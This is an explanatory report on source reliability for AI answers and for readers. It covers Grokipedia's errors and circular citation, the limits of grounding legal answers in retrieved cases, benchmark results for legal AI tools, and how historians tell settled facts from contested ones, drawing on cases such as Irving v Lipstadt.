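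Grokipedia's articles stay close to Wikipedia's but still contain errors. Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia with GPT-5-mini, which wrote from memory, on the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia subjects that Grokipedia also covered. GPT-5-mini's articles were more factual, though only about half as similar to Wikipedia's as Grokipedia's were. Adair, a journalist, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Another article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Adair did find that Grok was good at digging up details that Wikipedia lacked.

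Other assistants cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson quote a March 2026 analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many.

### Circular citation

Once a machine-written claim is on the web, a system may retrieve it and cite it as independent confirmation. Suppose a model writes an encyclopedia article about Mill Bridge from memory and gives the wrong opening year:

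| Month | Page | Year given | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Machine-written encyclopedia | 1905 | None |
| February | Travel blog | 1905 | The encyclopedia |
| March | Local news site, copying the blog | 1905 | None |
| April | The encyclopedia, after an update | 1905 | The news site |

A chatbot that searches in May will find three pages that agree, and the encyclopedia now cites a news site. All of this comes from one guess, but repetition alone swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

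Parts of this chain already exist, though none of the following cases shows a complete circle. Wikimedia sites account for about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis, so a reader who finds the same date in Grokipedia and Wikipedia may mistake a copy for independent confirmation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, X's Community Notes and chatbot answers. Some Community Notes writers also cite Grok's posts as evidence. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta recalls that Grokipedia's first article about her repeated a false claim that her team had censored 22 million tweets. She could trace the claim because she knew the story, which few readers would.

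### Pages written to be cited

Businesses that want AI systems to mention them also write or edit web content so that AI search will use it, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Much of this is harmless, such as a hotel stating its opening dates clearly. But Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that the work also includes editing content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, where readers expect contributors to be disinterested. Her colleague Carl Miller warns that states could adopt the same techniques, though Demos doesn't accuse the industry of working for states.

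The techniques may achieve less than their sellers hope. In an experiment by Guerra and colleagues, page features that earlier studies had linked to citation made no detectable difference, while the website's standing mattered a great deal. But only ten of the 56 pages lacked the features, so the study could rule out a doubling of the odds of citation but not a smaller effect.

### Defences

A provenance record states who published a page, when, and what it is based on. Such records help only if search systems use them. When Guerra and colleagues analysed ChatGPT's web searches, pages that clearly stated their author, publisher and date were slightly less likely to be retrieved than otherwise similar pages. The records also have to stay accurate, and Grokipedia's edit log did not.

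Publication dates can reveal copying. In the Mill Bridge example, sorting the pages by date leads back to the encyclopedia, which had no source. But the earliest page isn't always the most reliable, especially after breaking news, when false reports may appear before official information. Dates on web pages can also be wrong or change when a site updates the page.

It is safer to trace a claim to its first source and check that the source exists. In NPR's test, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and it attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. By contrast, when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT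 noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

An independence check groups pages that share an origin and counts each group once. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, suggest looking for several authoritative sources and flagging topics that mostly little-known sites discuss. They don't report testing this. The approach could catch many planted claims, but it would also flag a careful local newspaper that alone covered a story, so a warning would be fairer than excluding the page.

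Developers can also exclude sources. The TildeOpen team removed the Pravda sites and others under EU sanctions from its training data. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters its training data and blocks untrustworthy websites, yet its chatbot still repeated 38% of the pro-China claims, in one case citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A blocklist works only for sites that somebody has identified and chosen to block. A curated collection also keeps out unknown sites, but it can answer fewer questions.

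Publishing reliable pages reduces the problem. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. Wack and other researchers also found that once fact-checks enter a model's training data, they can greatly improve its answers. Even a single fact-check in another language can help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in its answer.

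## What does it take to ground an answer in the law?

A legal answer can cite a genuine document, quote it accurately and still be wrong, because the document may have no legal force in the reader's country or may have lost it years ago. A system therefore has to check the legal standing of every source it uses, as well as keep false pages out of its collection.

### Rank, territory and date

A legal source gets its authority from rules about who may make law, unlike a newspaper, which earns it by being right. A constitution usually ranks above the statutes that a legislature passes, and statutes rank above the regulations that agencies issue under them. If a regulation contradicts its statute, the statute prevails, no matter how expert the agency is.

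In common-law countries such as England and the United States, court decisions are also a source of law. A precedent is an earlier decision on a similar question. It is binding if the later court must follow it, and persuasive if the court may consider it but does not have to follow it. The California Supreme Court's decisions on California law bind the state's lower courts, but are at most persuasive in Nevada.

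Precedents can also stop being binding. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, higher courts can typically overrule lower ones but not the reverse, and a court can overrule its own decisions only if they don't bind it. A decision also stops binding later courts if it was *per incuriam*, meaning the judges overlooked an authority they had to follow.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether the cited authority permits each legal claim, given the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the source's status. By this standard, citing a real authority that doesn't permit the claim is also a hallucination.

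### One question, four checks

Suppose a driver in California can't produce any identification and asks a chatbot whether the police may search the car for it without a warrant. The chatbot answers that they may search places where a wallet could be hidden, and cites *In re Arturo D.*, a 2002 decision of the California Supreme Court. A careful reader would check four things:

1. **Does the case exist?** Yes. Anyone can find it by its citation.
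2. **Does it say this?** Yes. The court allowed a limited search of this kind.
3. **Does it bind this court?** A California trial court would have to follow it while it stood. A Nevada court would not.
4. **Is it still good law?** No. The California Supreme Court overruled it in *People v. Lopez* in 2019.

The chatbot's answer would have been right in 2018. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a commercial tool, Lexis+ AI, made almost exactly this mistake in 2024. The tool stated the rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited as support *Lopez*, the decision that abolished that rule.

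### Which errors does retrieval cure?

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common mistakes with the checks that catch them. The table adds what retrieval can do about each mistake.

| Error | What catches it | What retrieval does |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case | Looking up the citation | Largely prevents it, if the system can cite only decisions it found in a court database |
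| A real case, misdescribed | Reading the decision | Supplies the text, which the model can still misread |
| A real case, since overruled | A citator, which records how later courts treated a decision | Little, unless it also finds the later decision or the citator's record |

Searching the web doesn't by itself prevent a language model from inventing legal sources. In 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report that the Guardian understood the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

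Models misdescribe real cases partly because a court's opinion contains the facts, the parties' arguments and often the ruling under appeal, as well as the court's own decision. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's AI tool credited a court with recognising users' rights to their creations in the game *Second Life*, when the opinion was only describing what the defendant had announced. Lexis+ AI reported that a Missouri law made it a crime to camp on state land without permission, but the court in the case it cited had struck that law down.

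Overruled cases are hard for a retriever to detect because their text doesn't change. *Arturo D.* matches the driver's question as well today as it did in 2018, and only another document shows that it no longer applies. Lawyers therefore use commercial citators such as Shepard's and KeyCite, whose editors read later decisions and record how they treat earlier ones. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) separates several kinds of treatment. A later court may overrule a decision, criticise its reasoning, or "distinguish" it, which means finding that it doesn't apply to the new facts.

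Even a citator can miss an outdated rule. In a trial run by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case that merely described *Casey*. No court had overturned that case, so it carried a positive citator symbol. A system has to check both the case it cites and the decision the rule came from.

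Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without any citation, perhaps because it was designed to hide cases that its citator had flagged. If so, the safeguard also hid the warning that the rule might no longer be good law.

### How accurate are legal research tools?

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers promoted retrieval as a solution to hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested such claims between March and May 2024 with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't choose them based on the results. The questions covered general research, differences between jurisdictions, recent changes in the law, false premises and simple facts about cases. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement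 or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on just over one in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI, which drew only on articles by its publisher's own lawyers, also hallucinated on just over one in six, and gave incomplete answers to 62%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents. These products have changed since, so the rates are out of date, but they disproved the strongest marketing claims of the time.

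Later studies measure different tasks, so their results don't form a trend. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states. The answers came from a survey that takes government lawyers over six months to compile. One question was whether a state can recover overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment payments.

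| System | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's survey tool returned "yes" too often. It accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. Lexis's tool missed most of the laws it was supposed to find. STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers helped build, attaches the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each passage before a model evaluates it, so a rule is less likely to be separated from its exception.

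Some of STARA's apparent errors were omissions in the official survey. For example, the survey had missed programmes that help unemployed people start businesses, or the laws authorising them, in five states. After corrections, STARA's accuracy was 92%. The researchers didn't check the commercial tools' apparent errors in the same way, so only the uncorrected figures allow a fair comparison. The omissions also show why a government summary of the law has less authority than the statutes.

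Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8%, for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, to 48%, for Llama-3.1-8B with embeddings on data protection. A second rate counts only contradicted claims, so it should never exceed the first, but it is twice as high for that GPT-5 system on the civil code. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, although the gap between strong and weak models is plausible.

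The most demanding recent test is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI. Practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions about US law and listed the elements a correct answer must contain, about nine per question. An answer passes only if it contains every element and all its cited links are valid. If a model got each of nine elements right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all nine right only 39% of the time.

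Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the 13 models in the study, passing 42.9% of the questions when it could search the web and a database of court decisions. Without these tools it passed 8.7%, which is strong evidence that good legal answers depend on documents. When partial credit was given, it scored 85.4% with the tools. But averaged over all the models, answers to 29.5% of the questions lacked at least one of the elements that the lawyers considered most important.

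Newer models do better. In the 5 November 2026 edition of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 208 questions. If the set is that size, Gemini leads the next three models by one question.

The benchmark gives no score for lawyers working under the same conditions, so a pass rate of 56% doesn't show that a lawyer would do better. In an earlier Vals AI study, three legal AI products and ChatGPT all scored within four points of each other and were more accurate than lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

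### Invented cases in court

The best-known sanction for invented citations came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, which Charlotin summarises in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Two New York lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because they had persisted instead of correcting the error.

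US federal courts already had a rule that a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The judge quoted by Hicks wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in 2025. His database grew from 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate UK list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

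The database shows that the problem is widespread and involves professionals. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The database can't show what share of filings contain invented citations, because nobody has counted the filings without them. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison between countries. In October 2026, the US accounted for 1,492 of 2,184 cases, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI, but Charlotin told Robert that US court information is easier to obtain.

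The trend is uncertain too. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a decline Charlotin attributes mostly to better AI. But the database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and it lists only 117 for the fourth quarter so far. Some of the additions must therefore belong to earlier quarters, and the third-quarter figure may still rise.

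In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (June 2026) were less optimistic about the models. They asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached to the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, though stronger models have come out since.

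### Who has to check?

By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. Some courts now require filers to verify their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 rule change that requires them to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The docket number, SC2026-0673, is in the Florida Supreme Court's format. This wording covers invented and misquoted cases more clearly than overruled ones, since a lawyer can accurately cite a case that has been overruled.

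AI can help with the checking, but it also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different agent system, found 63%, and 76% of its flags were right. Half the excerpts contained an inserted error, so in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false.

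Grounding an answer in the law is difficult partly because legal records are hard to access. CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions, is incomplete and does not show whether a precedent is still good law. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener as errors, compared with 25% for GPT-5. The page numbers needed to check exact references are often available only from commercial publishers. People without a lawyer, who are the most likely to need these checks, are the least likely to have a subscription. Canada has a free national database, so one Canadian tribunal could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

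### What does a judgment establish?

A genuine judgment that is still in force is the best source for what the court decided, but its other contents have different kinds of authority. Suppose a county sues the builder of Mill Bridge after part of it collapses:

| Part of the judgment | Example | What a citation to it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The builder must pay £50,000 | That the court ordered the payment |
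| Holding | Builders owe this duty to later owners | The law for the courts it binds, until a court or legislature changes it |
| Finding of fact | The builder used weak steel | That the evidence in this case met the required standard of proof |
| Passing remark | A designer might also be liable | A persuasive opinion at most |
| Party's argument | The county knew about the fault | Only that the party argued this |

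In an ordinary civil case, the county has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A criminal court could therefore acquit the builder of fraud and a civil court could order the builder to pay for the same conduct, without contradiction. An acquittal means that the prosecution didn't prove its case, not that the court found the accused innocent.

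Courts also decide on limited evidence. They usually rely on what the parties present, and they may exclude a relevant document because of how someone obtained it. A party may concede a fact to save money, or lose by not turning up. When a US court considers whether to dismiss a claim at the outset, it generally assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so a retrieved sentence such as "the builder used weak steel" may be an assumption the court never tested.

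An answer should therefore say that the court found, on the balance of probabilities, that the builder used weak steel, and name the court and year. This keeps the finding's value as evidence, which can be considerable when witnesses have faced cross-examination and the judge has explained the reasoning. It also leaves room for engineers or historians to reach a different conclusion from records the court never saw. (The libel case *Irving v Lipstadt*, in which a judge examined historical evidence in detail, tests this boundary.)

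### Split courts and open questions

Courts of equal rank can disagree, and their conflicting rules can both be law in different places. Each US federal appeals court covers a region, and its decisions bind the federal trial courts there. If Court A holds that a federal tenancy statute protects lodgers, Court B holds that it doesn't, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question, the federal trial courts in each region must follow their own appeals court.

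| Where the reader's case would be heard | What the answer should say |
|---|---|
| Court A's region | Lodgers have protection here; Court B disagrees, and the Supreme Court could settle the matter |
| Court B's region | Lodgers have no protection here; Court A disagrees, and the Supreme Court could settle the matter |
| A region whose appeals court hasn't ruled | The question is open here; these are the two rules and the reasons for each |
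| Unknown | Ask where the reader is, or give both rules with the places where they apply |

Court A's rule binds the trial courts in its region, so a neutral summary of both views would mislead a lodger there about the present law, though such a summary suits many conflicts of opinion. Relying on a count of courts would also mislead the lodger. If five other appeals courts agreed with Court B, that might help to predict what the Supreme Court would do, but it wouldn't change the rule in Court A's region. The answer should also give the date on which the model checked the law, since one new decision can end the split.

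In the study by Drozdov and colleagues, answers passed on 20.4% of the questions that required combining several authorities or resolving conflicts between them, compared with 29.9% of other questions. The pass rate was 17.9% for questions about whether courts agree or disagree, although there were only 27 of these. It was 28.7%, close to the average, for questions about whether a rule was still good law. Models with search tools seem to have more trouble reconciling authorities than finding out whether one is out of date.

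When no court has decided a question, a system should give the text of the statute and the closest precedents, and label any conclusion as a prediction. It should also distinguish "no court has ruled on this" from "the search found no ruling". There is less evidence on how well models do this. *Legal Research Bench* includes only questions whose answers lawyers could agree on, which leaves out much of the law that people go to court over.

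## How can a settled fact be told from a contested one?

A supreme court can end a legal dispute by ruling on it, but no institution can settle questions of history or science that way. Whether a fact in those fields is settled depends on the evidence and on whether competent, independent researchers agree. A fact is contested when such researchers, or recognised authorities, disagree about it for reasons they can state. Disagreement alone is weak evidence that a fact is contested, because somebody disputes almost every well-known fact.

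### How historians test a source

Historians use source criticism, a set of questions for working out how much a document can prove. In their classic French manual, Langlois and Seignobos (1906), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, begin with whether the text is intact and who wrote it. Only then do they consider what it means and whether the writer was honest and accurate. Suppose a letter gives 3 May 1904 as the day Mill Bridge opened:

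| Test | What a historian would ask about the letter |
|---|---|
| Origin | Do the paper, handwriting and postmark fit the supposed writer and date? |
| Closeness | Was the writer there, and how soon afterwards did they write? |
| Purpose | Did the writer have a reason to mislead, such as a claim against the builder? |
| Independence | Did the writer take the date from a newspaper? |
| Corroboration | Do other records, such as the council's minutes, give the same date? |
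| Survival | Who kept the letter, and what did they throw away? |

A source can do well on one test and fail another. In 1914, several European governments published diplomatic documents to justify going to war. The French collection, the Yellow Book, included a telegram from France's ambassador in Russia. The original reported only that Russia had ordered general mobilisation. In the published version, Russia was responding to general mobilisation by Austria-Hungary, which actually gave its order a day after Russia did. The Yellow Book was official and close to the event, but its editors had a motive to change the text, and historians exposed the change by comparing the published telegram with the original.

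Agreement between sources helps show that a fact is settled only if the sources didn't copy each other. The French historian Marc Bloch advised looking for the plagiarist when three witnesses give identical testimony, according to a passage that Shaplin (2020) reproduces. Bloch also warned against resolving a disagreement by taking the midpoint, such as concluding that two times two is four and a half because one neighbour says four and another says five.

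The philosopher Aviezer Tucker analyses corroboration as a comparison of probabilities, according to a review of his book *Our Knowledge of the Past* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Suppose two letters both mention that the mayor's hat blew into the river when Mill Bridge opened. If each writer had a 1% chance of inventing that detail, the chance that both invented it independently is 1 in 10,000. A common cause is far more likely. It could be the event itself or a newspaper report that both writers had read, so a historian would next look for such a report. Historians rarely calculate these probabilities, but a rough estimate is often enough.

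### What is the dispute about?

People can disagree about the past for very different reasons, and more research helps with only some of them.

| Subject of the dispute | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | What happened to the two princes who disappeared from the Tower of London in 1483? | A new document or physical find |
| Conflicting evidence | Who fired first at Lexington in 1775, when each side's witnesses blamed the other? | A better, independent source |
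| Definitions | Did the Second World War begin in 1937, when Japan invaded China, or in 1939? | An agreed definition |
| Recognition of an authority | Is Kosovo part of Serbia? | A political agreement |
| Causes and responsibility | Why did the First World War break out? | New evidence may narrow the dispute but seldom ends it |
| Values | Was it right to drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima? | Evidence can correct factual mistakes, but not decide the moral question |

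A contested question usually rests on facts that all sides accept. Kosovo's parliament declared independence on 17 February 2008, and Serbia rejected the declaration. Both governments accept that the declaration was made but disagree about its legal effect. Sources can also seem to disagree more than they do. Two historians may give very different death tolls for the same war because only one of them counts deaths from famine.

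### From a settled date to disputed blame

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Within six weeks, most of Europe's great powers were at war. Some claims about those weeks are as certain as any in history, but historians have argued about others for a century.

| Claim | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July | The telegram declaring war, and several governments' records | Settled |
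| On 5 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Austria-Hungary Germany's support | The Austro-Hungarian ambassador's report that day, and the German chancellor's telegram the next | Settled |
| Russia ordered general mobilisation before Austria-Hungary did | Both countries' orders | Settled, despite the Yellow Book |
| Germany's leaders wanted a European war and didn't merely risk one | Official papers, diaries and memoirs | Contested |
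| Germany bears the main responsibility for the war | All of the above, and a standard of blame | Contested |

Officials in rival governments recorded the early decisions separately, so historians can check the documents against one another. Intentions are harder to establish because fewer people knew them and many had reasons to disguise them later. One important source is the diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to the German chancellor. His entries for July 1914 survive on loose sheets, unlike most of the diary from the war years, and historians disagree about whether he rewrote them.

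In 1961, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders bore a decisive share of the responsibility for the First World War. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spread it more widely among the powers. The two historians largely agree about who sent which telegram and when, but disagree about which decisions mattered most and what the people making them expected to happen. A newly discovered document might show what the chancellor wanted, but readers would still have to decide how to weigh a German promise against a Russian mobilisation.

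A treaty can't establish that a fact is settled either. In Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles, Germany accepted responsibility for the losses the war had caused the Allies. The treaty is the best source for what Germany signed, but Germany's acceptance is poor evidence of who caused the war, because it signed under the threat of renewed fighting.

### When does agreement count as evidence?

Most people can't examine the telegrams of 1914, so they have to rely on historians' conclusions. Agreement among historians is stronger evidence when they reached it independently. Suppose 101 historians each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if they all judge independently, but only 60% of the time if 100 of them follow the other one. Real historians fall somewhere in between, because they share teachers and archives but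 also build careers by correcting one another.

Readers are bad at noticing when several reports rely on a single source. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion supported by such reports as in one supported by reports with independent sources.

In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, Tucker proposes a test that an outsider can partly apply. By this test, agreement is a sign of knowledge if the group is large, uncoerced, and more varied than any group that believes something incompatible. Historians who are Jewish and gentile, German and British, left-wing and right-wing agree that the Holocaust happened. No single bias could explain their agreement, but shared knowledge can. By contrast, most nineteenth-century defenders of forged "ancient" national poems belonged to the nation whose past the poems glorified.

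Philosophers also study what two equally qualified people should do when they disagree. In an example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen and Adam Elga argue that each should become much less confident. Thomas Kelly replies that the bill still counts as evidence, so the friend who calculated correctly has less reason to give way.

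Disagreement matters most when the two sides are equally informed and careful. If two friends are splitting a bill and one says they owe $450 each, more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably assume a mistake. The quality of dissent therefore matters more than its volume. Serious dissenters know the main evidence, answer objections to their view, and offer an explanation that accounts for at least as much as the accepted one. A question can be contested even if only a small minority meets this standard.

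A claim also becomes more secure when able critics have tried to refute it and failed. If only one local history gives the year a village bridge opened, and nobody has checked it, the year is undisputed but hardly settled. Many details on obscure subjects are in this position, so finding no disagreement in a search doesn't show whether a claim has survived criticism or was never checked.

### Revision and denial

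Historians change their accounts all the time, so departing from the accepted version isn't a sign of bad faith. Tucker distinguishes three reasons for revision:

- **New evidence**, such as the opening of an archive, can make a different account more probable.
- **A new sense of what is important** can redirect attention. The rise of totalitarian states led historians to study the Anabaptists who ruled the German city of Münster in the sixteenth century.
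- **New values** can change how historians judge people and events, even when the facts stay the same.

Denial differs from all of these because new evidence has no effect on it. Tucker argues that deniers choose claims for their "therapeutic" value, meaning how they make an audience feel, rather than for precision, consistency and explanatory power. Ordinary historians also have political loyalties, but they let the evidence override those loyalties. Tomáš Masaryk led the Czech national movement and later became the first president of Czechoslovakia, yet he helped expose supposedly ancient Czech poems as forgeries.

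Tucker contrasts Holocaust deniers with Ernst Nolte, a German historian who presented Nazism partly as a reaction to Soviet communism. Tucker considers Nolte's causal argument weak and his purpose apologetic. But Nolte accepted the evidence that the Holocaust happened, so his opponents could argue with him about its interpretation.

Conspiracy theories need a similar check, since real conspiracies do occur. Tucker discusses a claim that the communist secret police ran Charter 77, the Czechoslovak dissident movement, and made a deal with its leaders to share power after 1989. The main evidence was that many people from the old elite kept their positions. But this also happened in other post-communist countries, because the regimes had left few experienced people to replace them. Negotiated handovers in South Africa and Latin America left documents, whereas nobody has found evidence of the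 supposed Czechoslovak deal. Treating that absence as proof of a cover-up makes the theory impossible to refute.

Tucker goes too far in writing that Holocaust deniers are exclusively Nazis or Nazi sympathisers. Paul Rassinier, one of the first French deniers, was a socialist who had been a prisoner at Buchenwald. A group's make-up can suggest bias, but how its members handle evidence is a more reliable test.

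### What the court decided in *Irving v Lipstadt*

An English court applied that test to David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany. He sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and Penguin Books over a book that called him a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. English libel law required the defendants to prove that the book's claims about him were true. *Irving V. Lipstadt* explains that the defence relied mainly on expert witnesses and called no survivors, because it didn't want to put the Holocaust itself on trial.

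In *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited*, the judge, Gray (2000), ruled for the defendants. He found that Irving had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence for ideological reasons and was an active Holocaust denier. He also stressed that deciding what had happened in Nazi Germany was "a task for historians", not for him. His role was to compare Irving's work with what an objective historian would conclude from the evidence. On that basis, he found that no fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt that the gas chambers at Auschwitz killed hundreds of thousands of Jews.

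The judgment is therefore the right source for the court's findings about Irving. For the Holocaust itself, the surviving records and the historians who study them are better sources. The defendants did not prove all their claims. For example, they failed to justify the claim that Irving had put glass plates of Joseph Goebbels's diaries at risk in a Moscow archive. Gray decided that the unproved claims did no material harm to Irving's reputation, given the seriousness of what the defendants had proved. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in July 2001, according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*.

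Gray's reasoning is a detailed example of source criticism. He accepted several of Irving's points, including that few documents from the time referred clearly to killing by gas and that some witnesses had exaggerated. But the building plans, official letters, physical remains and testimony supported one another, and he found no evidence that the witnesses had copied each other's accounts.

A letter from June 1943 gave the capacity of the camp's ovens as 4,756 corpses a day, far more than deaths from disease would have required. Irving called it a forgery, and Gray acknowledged that it had odd features. But two archives held copies, and a court had used the letter in 1948. By then, Soviet and Polish investigators had already published higher figures, so a forger would have had little reason to give a lower one.

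Irving also pointed out that the camp's "death books" recorded no deaths by gassing. But the books covered only registered prisoners, and the guards sent people they had selected to die straight to the gas chambers without registering them. Since the books would not have included these deaths, their absence is not evidence that the gassings didn't happen.

Gray looked at the direction of Irving's errors to decide whether they were deliberate. He found no case in which Irving had misread the evidence to Hitler's disadvantage. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or harm Hitler's reputation, ten mistakes would all help it only about once in 1,000 times. A sincere admirer could also make one-sided mistakes, so this pattern alone would show bias but not intent. Gray therefore also considered Irving's explanations, political activities and double standards. For example, Irving had rejected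 the letter about the ovens while relying on a forged order that inflated the death toll of the Dresden bombing.

### Due weight and rival values

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors must describe all the significant views found in reliable sources, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. Editors call this due weight. A view's popularity with the public doesn't count, so the article on the Earth doesn't present the flat Earth as a rival theory, although a separate article can describe the people who believe the Earth is flat.

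The policy also forbids editors from stating a seriously contested claim as fact, or from attributing an uncontested fact to somebody as if it were an opinion, as in "According to some historians, the Holocaust happened." How well the policy works depends on how well editors choose reliable sources.

A database can't qualify a claim with a carefully worded sentence, but it can store more than one value. In Wikidata, editors can give each value its own references and one of three ranks. For Mill Bridge, the entries might be:

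| Opening year | Reference | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | County register | Preferred |
| 1905 | Newspaper | Normal |
| 1940 | Tourist website that swapped two digits | Deprecated |

Editors mark a value "deprecated" when they consider it wrong but want to keep it on record, often with the reason, so that nobody unknowingly adds it again. If the register and the newspaper were equally reliable, both years could keep the normal rank. Editors can also attach a note naming who disputes a value.

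The simplest kind of Wikidata query returns only the values with the highest rank, so a chatbot that uses it would get 1904 but not 1905. A "preferred" rank doesn't always mean a value is better supported. For a city's population, it usually marks the latest figure, and older figures may be just as accurate for their own years.

### What false balance does to readers

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. In 2018, a BBC local radio station invited the Green campaigner Rupert Read to debate a climate change denier on whether climate change was real. Read refused, but the debate went ahead with another guest.

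*The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) traces the harm of balanced reporting to a way of reasoning that is often sensible. If the only two experts you can consult disagree about who painted a picture, it makes sense to suspend judgement. A listener who hears one speaker from each side of the climate debate seems to be in the same position, although about 97% of climate scientists were on one side at the time. The listener can therefore reach a false conclusion about the evidence without reasoning carelessly.

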